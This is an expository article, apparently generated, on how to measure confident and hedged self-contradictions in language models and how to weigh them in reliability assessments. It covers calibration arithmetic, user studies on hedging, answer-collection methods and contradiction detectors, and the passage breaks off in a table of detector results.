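# Confident contradiction in language models: measuring self-inconsistency and penalising it in reliability assessments

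## What a confident contradiction is and why it may count for more than a hedged one

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model contradicts itself when it makes two statements about the same question, time and scope that cannot both be true, whether in one answer or in different answers. The contradiction is confident if the model asserts both statements without a hedge or gives both a high probability, and hedged if it marks at least one as uncertain ("possibly", "I'm not sure, but", "about 60%"). Self-inconsistency is the wider tendency of a model's outputs to conflict with one another, and contradictions are its clearest cases.

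Contradictions are useful for judging a model's reliability because an assessor can use them to detect errors without an answer key. If a model calls a medicine both safe and unsafe in pregnancy, the assessor knows that one of the statements is false. Whether to mark the model down further for sounding sure both times is a separate question, which depends partly on who or what reads the output.

### Why one model answers the same question differently

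The simplest cause of self-contradiction is chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. An early pick can settle the whole answer, since everything after it has to continue the text already there. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT being asked which country has the highest life expectancy and sometimes answering Japan and sometimes Hong Kong, which was correct for 2023.

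The problem remains even without the randomness, because a change of wording changes the probabilities themselves. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that adding an expression such as "I'm certain it's" to trivia prompts lowered the accuracy of the models' answers, even though such words have no bearing on the facts. Earlier turns of a conversation also affect the probabilities, since they are part of the text that the model continues. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) cite many studies in which models changed an answer after a user challenged it. They add that a single response can also contain conflicts, since developers do not train models to produce only logically consistent statements.

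Most variation between a model's responses is harmless. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions. They then repeated or rephrased the questions, or asked whether the first answer was correct, and compared 60 pairs of responses. They sorted the differences into five types. The main answers differed in only one type, and the most common type was paraphrase.

Consistency is also distinct from accuracy and from calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and accuracy (of the statements to which a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, 80% are true). A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent and always wrong, and if it gives that answer with 95% confidence, it is also badly calibrated. Conversely, a model guessing which side a hidden coin shows might answer heads in half of its runs and tails in the other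 half, each time with 50% confidence. Its answers often conflict, but its confidence matches its accuracy. Real models tend to be overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported confidence averaging 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique that samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. The overview *Self-Consistency & Contradiction* warns that the gains from this voting do not show that the underlying model's answers agree with each other.

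### Three pairs of probabilities

Suppose an assessor asks a model how probable a claim P is and then, in a fresh conversation, how probable its negation is. The rules of probability require the two answers to add up to 1. Probabilities that follow these rules are called coherent, even if they don't match the facts. The examples below use three possible pairs of replies.

| Pair | Probability of P | Probability of not-P | Sum | Mean confidence minus 0.5 |
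|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.025 |

A is a confident contradiction, and B is a hedged one. C is not a contradiction in the ordinary sense, because a probability of 0.10 for not-P implies 0.90 for P. Both replies therefore favour P, and the probabilities they imply for it differ by only 0.05.

An assessor can calculate the last column without knowing whether P is true. Exactly one of P and not-P is true, so mean accuracy over the pair is always 0.5. Mean confidence in A is 0.95, which exceeds that accuracy by 0.45. In B the excess is 0.10. For stated probabilities p and q, the excess is (p + q)/2 − 1/2, or half the amount by which p + q exceeds 1. In A, the model gave a probability of 0.95 to a false statement, although the assessor cannot tell which of the two it was.

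When conflicting answers do not exhaust the possibilities, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on overconfidence. Japan and Hong Kong cannot both have the highest life expectancy, but some third country might. Mean accuracy over the two answers is therefore at most 0.5. If the model gave each answer a confidence of 0.95, its overconfidence is at least 0.45, rising to 0.95 if both answers are wrong. With three mutually exclusive answers at 0.95 each, mean accuracy is at most one third and overconfidence is at least about 0.62.

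A single pair like A does not prove that a model is badly calibrated overall. A calibrated model is still wrong on 5% of the statements it holds at 0.95, and some of those errors could turn up in contradictory pairs. But half of the statements in such pairs are false, so if more than 10% of the statements held at 0.95 belonged to pairs like A, the error rate at that level would exceed 5% even if all the others were true. The corresponding limit for statements at 0.60 is 80%, since a calibrated model is wrong on 40% of them. A calibrated model can therefore have many hedged contradictions but few confident ones, which seems the strongest reason for giving confident ones more weight.

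When the replies agree, as in C, the method reveals little. If P is false, the model is confidently wrong both times, and the pair of replies gives almost no sign of it.

### What the reader of one answer can see

An assessor sees both replies, but a user usually sees only one because, as Lee and colleagues observe, most systems built on language models return a single result. Someone who receives P at 0.95 cannot tell that a different phrasing would have produced not-P at 0.95. In case B the user also misses the conflict but sees the 0.60, which serves as a warning. The practical argument for treating the two cases differently depends on whether people act on such a warning.

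Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 participants, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group saw unhedged answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. A second group saw the same answers, but a random half opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group got impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but"), and a fourth worked without the AI. First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the participants' own accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

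In an exploratory breakdown, the gain came from questions that the AI got wrong, where participants' accuracy rose from 33.0% without hedges to 47.8% with first-person ones. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that the AI got right. People without the AI scored 64.7% on the questions it got wrong, so the hedges recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong answers. The hedges were placed at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have prompted people to check the answers themselves. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

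Hedging helps more when the hedges fall on errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the turns where the system was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not significant, and acceptance of the correct turns it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

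That second result is closer to ordinary use, where the model chooses its own hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets and compared each hedging phrase with the model's sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the statement. The confidence behind a given phrase varied by task, and different phrases reflected similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation across tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether a model hedges is probably some indication of its confidence, but its choice between "probably" and "I think" indicates little.

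Readers, however, do respond to small differences in how confidently an answer is worded. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures the resulting risk by multiplying the probability that people rely on an emphatically worded answer by the model's rate of overconfidence. Of the four languages studied, Japanese had the highest risk, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure. A confident contradiction includes a false statement in the wording that people are most likely to rely on.

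Not every signal of uncertainty makes people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 participants to answer medical questions with help from a model that showed its uncertainty in one of three forms, or not at all. Shading individual words by their uncertainty increased agreement with the AI. Scores for each step of the reasoning did not change agreement but reduced fact-checking, as if participants had treated the scores as a substitute for searching. No form reliably improved accuracy. Results for verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" therefore can't be assumed to hold for numerical scores or red shading.

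### When both sides are in view

A user who sees both halves of a contradiction can take it as a warning. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered hard factual questions with access to prepared responses from a fictional model, half of which were wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One response answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

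The researchers found these contradictions in the material rather than planting them, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others, and some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. It is more sobering that people accepted the contradictory texts 69.7% of the time, even though the texts were short and spotting the conflicts took no expertise.

Lee and colleagues controlled whether the AI's answers conflicted by giving 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages named the United Kingdom (correct) and others Germany. Conflicting passages lowered people's rating of the AI's capacity and raised their scores on comprehension questions, though the rise in scores was significant only for readers of two passages. Among participants whose first answer had differed from the AI's,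 54 of 57 adopted the AI's answer when they saw a single passage or several that agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

All these experiments used prepared material and a narrow task. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that such studies establish the effect of a cue under controlled conditions, whereas users in real conversations meet many cues mixed together. We should not assume that the effects would be the same size in a deployed product, though for plain first-person hedges their direction is more likely to hold.

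### When software reads the answer

The arguments for treating a hedged contradiction more leniently assume that somebody reads the hedge. An insurer's program might ask a model whether a policy covers a certain kind of damage, extract "yes" or "no" from the reply, and pay or refuse the claim accordingly. Suppose the model replies "yes, probably", at 0.60, when asked whether the policy covers the damage, and gives the same reply, also at 0.60, when asked on another day whether the policy excludes it. The program stores "yes" both times, so whether the customer is paid depends on which question the programmer wrote. Pair A would produce the same stored records and the same harm.

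The conclusion changes if the program also reads the probability and sends every answer below 0.80 to a clerk. B then goes to the clerk while A goes straight through, so the confident contradiction is much more dangerous. An assessor therefore has to know how the model's output is used before deciding how much to reduce the penalty for a hedged contradiction. If the program keeps only the answer, hedged and confident contradictions should be penalised equally.

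## Deciding what counts as a contradiction and collecting answers to compare

The value of a penalty for contradictions depends on how accurately the assessor counts them. Two answers can differ and both be true, so the assessor needs a rule for which differences count as contradictions. The count also depends on how the assessor collects the answers, because a model that gives the same reply 30 times to one prompt may give a different one when the prompt is reworded.

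### A working test

Two answers contradict each other if they address the same question, with the same time and scope, and cannot both be true. This is easiest to judge if the assessor chooses questions with only one acceptable answer before collecting any responses.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave models sentences with a gap at the end, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", and checked whether a model filled both gaps with the same word. A model that answers NBC to one and ABC to the other contradicts itself. But a model that names Albania and then Bulgaria as a country bordering Greece does not, because both are correct. They therefore scored consistency only for the 31 of their 38 relations in which each subject has a single correct object.

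The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers to 61.1% of the pairs of wordings within those 31 relations. BERT-large predates chatbots, so the figure is now only of historical interest, but the restriction is still useful. The study also included a baseline that always named the most common object for each relation. It was perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time.

Answers can also differ without contradicting each other. Elazar and colleagues count two different cities as conflicting birthplaces, but not a city and its country. Software that only checks whether two answers match will record "Paris" and "France" as a conflict.

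### False alarms

Questions with several correct answers are the simplest source of false alarms. An assessor can replace "Name a country that borders Greece" with "Does Albania border Greece?", or ask for all the bordering countries and compare the lists. A shorter list contradicts a longer one only if the model presented the shorter list as complete.

Ambiguous questions are harder to spot. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model judging the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The claim is reasonable if it refers to European exploration but false if it refers to the first people to reach the continent. A model that accepts the claim one day and rejects it the next may have read it in two ways. Asking when Columbus first reached the Americas removes the ambiguity. If users are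 likely to ask the ambiguous version, though, the assessor may want to record separately how often the model picks one reading without mentioning the other.

Some facts change with time, so the assessor should put the date in the question. "Japan" and "Hong Kong" conflict as answers to which place had the highest life expectancy in 2023, but if the question gives no year, each could be right for a different year. Collecting all the answers within a few days also helps, especially if the model can search the web.

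Answers given under assigned roles do not necessarily contradict each other if the roles change what the model is asserting. If one prompt asks for the best case against a policy and another asks for the best case in favour, neither reply shows what the model would answer if asked directly. The same is true when the model speaks as a character in a story. But if a role changes only the manner of speaking, conflicting answers still count as a contradiction. For example, a model contradicts itself if it gives one maximum dose of paracetamol as a nurse and a different one as a pharmacist for the same patient.

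### Hedged statements

A workable rule is to record a contradiction when the two answers favour opposite sides. "Probably P" and "probably not P" contradict each other because "probably" implies a probability above 0.5, and the probabilities of P and not P must add up to 1. "Possibly P" and "possibly not P" are both true whenever the matter is open, so a model that gives one answer in each session may just be uncertain.

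| First answer | Second answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P | Not P | Confident contradiction |
| P | Probably not P | Hedged contradiction |
| Probably P | Probably not P | Hedged contradiction |
| Probably P | Possibly not P | Compatible |
| Possibly P | Possibly not P | Compatible |
| P | Possibly not P | No contradiction, but a change in confidence |
| P | I don't know | No contradiction, but a change in confidence |

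The last two rows are debatable because someone who flatly asserts P seems to rule out not-P, but "possibly not P" is compatible with thinking P very likely. This resembles pair C in the earlier table of probabilities, where both replies favoured P.

If a question asks for one place and a model gives the short answer "possibly Hong Kong", it has named its best guess, and an unhedged "Japan" in another session conflicts with that guess. It seems right to count this as a hedged contradiction. Two hedged guesses, "possibly Hong Kong" and "possibly Japan", could both come from a model that considers the two places about equally likely, so it is better to record them as instability. Other assessors might draw the line elsewhere, but it matters more that they draw it before they see the answers.

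### Both and neither

Ordinary logic gives a claim one of two values, true or false. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for computers that have to reason from conflicting or incomplete information. It adds the values "both" and "neither". An evaluator can use these values to distinguish a model that produces both an affirmation and a denial of the same claim from one that produces neither.

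Allen and colleagues put this into practice by asking the model in one prompt whether it can verify a claim and in another whether it can refute it. They sample several answers to each prompt and take the majority verdict. They treat the claim as accepted if the model says it can verify but not refute it, as rejected if the model says the reverse, and as a contradiction if the model says it can do both.

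They tried this on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have long since overtaken. The claims were question-answer pairs from two benchmarks, 400 from each. On average, the three larger models verified and also refuted about 30% of the claims, and did neither for about 11%. Results varied widely between model families. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the GPT models did both for 59.0% of claims and neither for almost none. The Claude models did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%.

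These two families failed to reach a definite verdict at similar rates, about 59% and 50%, but most of the GPT failures were contradictions, while most of the Claude failures were closer to abstention. A count of contradictions should leave out the second kind. The experiment does not show how confident the contradictions were, because each prompt required the model to end with one of two fixed phrases, with no room for a hedge.

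The study's medication example shows why an assessor has to check who made each statement. The researchers built a small knowledge base of 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some rules were deliberately false, such as the rule that benzodiazepines are non-addictive. A program applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 new claims, including the claim that Valium is non-addictive. GPT-4o then judged whether each derived claim could be supported and whether it could be refuted. The program reported 92 claims with evidence on both sides, 25 of them about opioids that the rules had classed as non-addictive.

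These 92 conflicts are between the knowledge base and GPT-4o. GPT-4o refuted the Valium claim and did not verify it, so it did not contradict itself. Counting the 92 as GPT-4o's contradictions would penalise it for correcting the knowledge base's errors. The same mistake is easy to make when a chatbot summarises a document and then disagrees with it.

The example also contains a "neither", because GPT-4o could not verify or refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. Declining to choose was the better answer here, since low doses protect some people and cause bleeding in others. In other cases, "neither" may come from how a claim is written. The program passed claims to the model in a logical shorthand, and the researchers warn that a vague label such as "Monitored(warfarin)" may fail to bring out knowledge the model has.

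### Questions about values

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so it is hard to apply the condition that only one answer can be right. A model might advise one person to tell a friend an unwelcome truth and another to wait, while following the same principle both times. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the principles behind the answers.

They started with 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and discarded those that scored too low on an automatic quality measure. Eleven models answered the paraphrases. For each question and answer, the researchers had a language model write a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong behaviour that would explain the answer. They converted each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar a model's rules for the same question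 were. A model counts as consistent if its rules are alike, even if its answers use different words.

The idea is more useful than the resulting score. The formulas as printed do not give a value between 0 and 1 when all the rules are identical, so it is hard to say what the best model's 0.681 means. The rules themselves are also a problem, because they are a model's guesses about the reasons for an answer. One example in the prompt turns the opinion that fighting a losing battle is never worth it into a rule about cowardice, a judgment the answer did not make. Measures of similar meaning can also rate "you should always report a colleague's theft" and "you should never report a colleague's theft" as close, because the two statements share a subject and most of their words.

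An assessor could keep the first half of the method but replace the second with the test used for factual statements, asking whether someone can follow both extracted rules in the situation the question describes. "Be honest" and "be kind" usually pass this test, but "always report theft" and "never report theft" fail it.

### Ways of collecting answers

After choosing the questions, the assessor has to get the model to answer each one more than once. Methods for doing this differ in what they hold constant, so each can reveal contradictions that the others miss.

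| Method | What changes between answers | What a conflict reveals | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing | The answer depends on chance | Ambiguous questions |
| Paraphrase | The wording | The answer depends on phrasing | A paraphrase that alters the question |
| Irrelevant context | The text around the question | The answer depends on its surroundings | Added text that carries a hint |
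| Negation | The claim becomes its opposite | The model accepts a claim and its denial | Opposites that leave a middle ground |
| Linked questions | The question asks about a consequence | The model's statements do not fit together | A link that does not hold |

Resampling the same prompt is the easiest method, but its main limitation is that it misses contradictions between prompts. A model can give the same answer every time to one prompt and a different answer to another. The results also depend on the temperature setting, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, the answers barely vary, so resampling finds almost no contradictions.

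The chance of finding a contradiction also rises with the number of answers collected. Suppose a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time. Two answers will conflict in 9.5% of cases, but a set of 30 will contain at least one conflict about 79% of the time. Comparing models by the share of questions with any contradiction therefore requires the same number of answers from each, or the model with the most answers will look worst.

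Users often rephrase questions, so paraphrases are a realistic test, but a paraphrase can easily become a different question. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 paraphrases written by people and checked all of them by hand. In one problem, the model has to say whether being too lazy to get out of bed makes it more or less acceptable to cancel a job interview. This reason can be paraphrased as lacking the motivation to leave your bed, but not as feeling too sick to get up, because illness is a good reason to cancel.

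Srikanth and colleagues also worked out how much of a model's unreliability comes from wording. Let θ be the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right. The probability that it gets two random phrasings both right or both wrong is then θ² + (1 − θ)², which the researchers average over all problems. For example, two models with an overall accuracy of 80% would both be expected to score 80% on an ordinary test with one phrasing per problem. If the first solves four problems in five under every phrasing and fails the fifth under every phrasing, its average is 1. If the second gets 80% of the phrasings right for each problem, its average is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

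This measure needs an answer key, and it suits problems with two possible answers. If the correct answer to an open question is Hong Kong, a model that answers "Japan" to one phrasing and "Norway" to another is wrong both times, so the measure counts it as consistent. Random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording, because a model whose answers vary at random will vary between phrasings too. To separate the two, an assessor can sample each phrasing several times and compare agreement within a phrasing with agreement between phrasings.

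A model that answers yes to everything will look consistent under resampling and paraphrasing, but it will contradict itself by also answering yes to the opposite question. Elazar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which models tended to produce both a fact and its negation. The paired prompts that ask a model to verify and refute a claim work similarly, as do requests for the probabilities of P and not-P. The opposites have to be exact. "Safe" and "unsafe" don't cover every case if the truthful answer is "safe with monitoring", so it's better to start with "Is it safe without monitoring?" and negate that.

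Linked questions ask about something that follows from an earlier answer. If a model says in one session that a person was born in Paris and in another that the person was born in Germany, the statements cannot both be true, even though they answer different questions. The assessor has to be certain of the link, in this case that Paris means the French capital. Three or more answers can also be inconsistent even if no two of them contradict each other. A model might say that Valium is a benzodiazepine, that no benzodiazepine is addictive and that Valium is addictive. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. If contradictions are defined as pairs, this kind of self-inconsistency has to be counted separately.

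With all five methods, the assessor should ask each question in a fresh session. Within one conversation, the first answer can make the second more similar to it and hide a conflict. Repeating a question may also suggest that the first answer was wrong, and the test then measures how the model responds to a user's challenge. Fresh sessions remove both effects, provided that the assessor also turns off any memory the product carries between conversations.

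Stored answers can also hide contradictions. The program that Allen and colleagues built keeps its first verdict on each claim and returns it whenever the claim comes up again, because their logic needs stable values. An assessor who tested such a system by repeating a question would get the same verdict every time, even if the underlying model would have contradicted itself.

### Adding irrelevant context

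Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared resampling and paraphrasing with a method that adds a sentence before the unchanged question. They call their measure Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. One question gives the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace on each of two days and asks for the difference. The altered version begins with the sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

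The researchers had GPT-4.1 write the added sentences, which were to be 5 to 15 words long, on the same topic, and neither support nor contradict the answer. They discarded sentences that were too similar to each other. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to the versions with an added sentence, since results in a pilot had stabilised after about 20. They used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to check whether two answers were the same. The main comparison covered 16 models and six benchmarks.

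C3 depends on three rates of agreement. The first is the chance that two answers to the original question match, the second is the same chance for two answers given after an added sentence, and the third is the chance that an answer from one set matches an answer from the other. The distance between the sets, known as maximum mean discrepancy, is the first rate plus the second minus twice the third. C3 is 1 minus half that distance. The table applies the formula to invented sets of 30 answers.

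| Original question | With added sentences | Agreement within each set | Agreement across sets | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Japan | All Japan | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All Japan | All Hong Kong | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All Japan | Half Japan, half Hong Kong | 1 and 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Half Japan, half Hong Kong | Half Japan, half Hong Kong | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

In the last row, the model contradicts itself about half the time but still scores slightly above full marks, because the formula is an estimate that can overshoot. C3 as defined measures how far the added sentences shift the answers, so it doesn't capture contradictions that are equally common with and without them. Agreement across sets is better for counting contradictions. Wu and colleagues also tested this agreement measure, and it did almost as well as C3 on SimpleQA.

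The researchers judged each measure by how well it separated questions that a model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that the measure ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also calculated the average gap between the measure and the model's accuracy. The table gives averages over the 16 models for SimpleQA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

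| Measure | AUROC, SVAMP | AUROC, SimpleQA | Gap from accuracy, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.166 |
| Resampling | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Paraphrase | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.411 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.778 |

C3 came first on average in all six benchmarks. Its lead over resampling was 0.079 on a test of common sense but only about 0.02 on school statistics, where no method did much better than guessing. Resampling had the higher AUROC on SimpleQA for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1.

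The paraphrase results need more caution. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrase is exactly 0.020 lower than for resampling in all 16 models. Separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern, so the study is weak evidence that added context works better than paraphrase.

C3's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported gaps for Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA imply that its repeated answers to the same prompt agreed less than a third of the time. The printed formula would then give it an average C3 of at least 0.34, but the reported gap from accuracy allows no more than about 0.19. The tables may use a different scaling for the distance. Until that is clear, the exact numbers seem less reliable than the finding that answers which stay the same when the context changes are more often right.

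To check that the added sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues tested 26 models on the school statistics questions and counted how many of the 30 answers were correct with and without the sentences. The differences centred near zero for all 26 models. If the sentences had tended to give away the answer or mislead, the counts should have shifted in one direction. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove each sentence neutral, since a hint in one sentence can cancel out a distraction in another. They report no such check for the other five benchmarks, including SVAMP, which produced the headline result.

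The check is stricter in one respect than it needs to be for counting contradictions. A sentence that distracts the model without changing the right answer lowers accuracy, but the conflicting answers that result are real contradictions. The problem is sentences that supply relevant information or change what the question means. Average accuracy won't reveal them, and they are hard to trace in this study because each question had 30 different sentences, apparently with one answer for each. An assessor who used five sentences and sampled six answers with each could see whether one sentence caused most of the change, and then read it.

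## Detecting contradictions and correcting for the detector's errors

Thirty answers to one question make 435 possible pairs, so an assessor with a few hundred questions needs software to detect contradictions. Because contradictions are often rare, a detector that correctly classifies about 97% of non-contradictory pairs can still raise more false alarms than true ones. The assessor therefore has to test the detector before using its output to penalise a model.

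### Classifiers and judges

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. It gives each new pair probabilities for entailment (if the first text is true, so is the second), contradiction, and neutral (neither). It takes little enough computation to run on thousands of pairs. Because it compares only the texts it receives, the assessor should turn short answers into full sentences. For example, "Warsaw" and "Paris" conflict only once they are written out as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Paris".

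An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that the assessor instructs to compare two texts. The assessor can also supply the question and the surrounding text, and ask for an explanation. A judge costs more to run, and its verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) chose its judge simply, by testing 13 models on sentence pairs for which at least 80% of human annotators had picked the same label and keeping the best performer, Gemma-4-31B-it. This weeds out poor judges, but pairs on which people agree are easier than many that an assessor will meet.

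### Two scores for the same five answers

The non-contradiction score compares an original answer with further answers to the same prompt. As CVS Health's *Non-Contradiction Probability* explains, an NLI classifier estimates the probability of contradiction for each pair twice, once with each text first, because the order can change the result. The score is 1 minus the average of all these estimates, so a score of 1 means no sign of contradiction.

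Semantic entropy uses the same kind of classifier to group answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which Farquhar and colleagues developed. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the groups. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 2.32 when five answers all differ in meaning.

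The table applies both methods to five answers to the question of where Marie Curie was born. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Probability of contradiction with the original, in each direction | Average | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw (original) | | | 1 |
| In Warsaw | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Warsaw, in 1867 | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Poland | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Paris | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.97 | 4 |

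The four averages have a mean of 0.26, so the non-contradiction score is 0.74. The groups hold 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the answers, which gives an entropy of 1.92. (The formula that Kossen and colleagues print for the shares divides by the number of groups, which would make them add up to more than 1. The divisor should be the number of answers.)

Only "Paris" conflicts with the other answers, but "Poland" and "Warsaw, in 1867" also raise the entropy. "Warsaw" entails "Poland" but not the reverse, so the two answers fall into separate groups. The next table shows the effect of changing the answers.

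| Five answers | Non-contradiction score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The set above | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| The same set with "Europe" in place of "Paris" | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| "Warsaw" four times and "Paris" once | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The set with no contradiction has much higher entropy than the set in which "Paris" conflicts with four identical answers. Entropy is therefore a poor basis for a contradiction penalty, though it may still help predict errors, since a model that varies its level of detail might be unsure.

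*Beyond Questions* (2026) gives a further reason to keep neutral pairs out of the count. The study used an NLI judge to compare facts from 20 models with reference material, then examined those labelled neutral or contradictory. The contradictions contained genuine errors by the models, while the neutral cases mostly reflected limits of the benchmark. Although the study compared facts with outside references, neutral labels probably also have several causes when a model's own answers are compared with each other.

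The non-contradiction score also has a weakness, because it depends on which answer happens to be the original. If "Paris" came first, it would conflict with all four other answers and the score would fall to about 0.03. Comparing every pair of answers is a better way to measure how often a model contradicts itself. In this case, 4 of the 10 pairs conflict.

### Early experiments

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, ChatGPT and two open models to describe 30 subjects from Wikipedia. They split each sentence into simple facts with three parts, such as "he", "was born" and a date. They then gave the model the text before the sentence and the first two parts of the fact, and asked for a new sentence that supplied the third. This produced two sentences about the same fact at the same position in the text. For the computer scientist William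 T. Freeman, who was born in 1957, ChatGPT first gave a birth date of 15 August 1955 and then 1960.

The researchers found at least one contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, the weakest model. The rate depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers only asked ChatGPT to continue the text, 5.1% of sentences led to a contradiction, because the new sentence was often about something else.

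The models are long out of date, but one result is relevant to the earlier calculation of overconfidence, in which mean accuracy over two conflicting answers was at most 0.5. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, which puts mean accuracy at only about 0.18. Accuracy may be higher than that, because the annotators counted a sentence as false if they found no support for it online. Even so, 0.5 seems generous for open questions.

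Mündler and colleagues also used the models as judges. The judge first explained whether two sentences conflicted and then answered yes or no. The researchers measured its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, and its recall, the share of real contradictions that it flagged. ChatGPT's F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are high, ranged from 78.6% to 83.7% depending on which model had written the text. When ChatGPT had to answer yes or no without explaining first, its recall on its own text fell from 83.2% to 65.4%, while its precision hardly changed.

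Weak detectors mostly missed contradictions. Vicuna-13B had a precision of 90.0% but found only 25.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text. A low count can therefore result from a weak detector rather than a consistent model.

Conflicts within a chain of reasoning were harder to find. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) tested models on short pronoun puzzles, such as who "she" is in "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." One response said that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner. GPT-4 detected such faulty reasoning with an F1 of 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for people.

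The researchers defined contradiction broadly, though. Their definition covers reasoning that contradicts itself, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The last case need not contain a contradiction, so the F1 scores don't show how well GPT-4 would do on contradictions alone. The low human score suggests that some cases were also open to dispute.

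### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tests whether detectors can identify wrong answers, which is a different task from finding contradictions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One detector, SelfCheck-NLI, uses an NLI classifier to compare a model's main answer with five sampled ones, much like the non-contradiction score. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

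| Task | SelfCheck-NLI | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Arithmetic | 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Science problems | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
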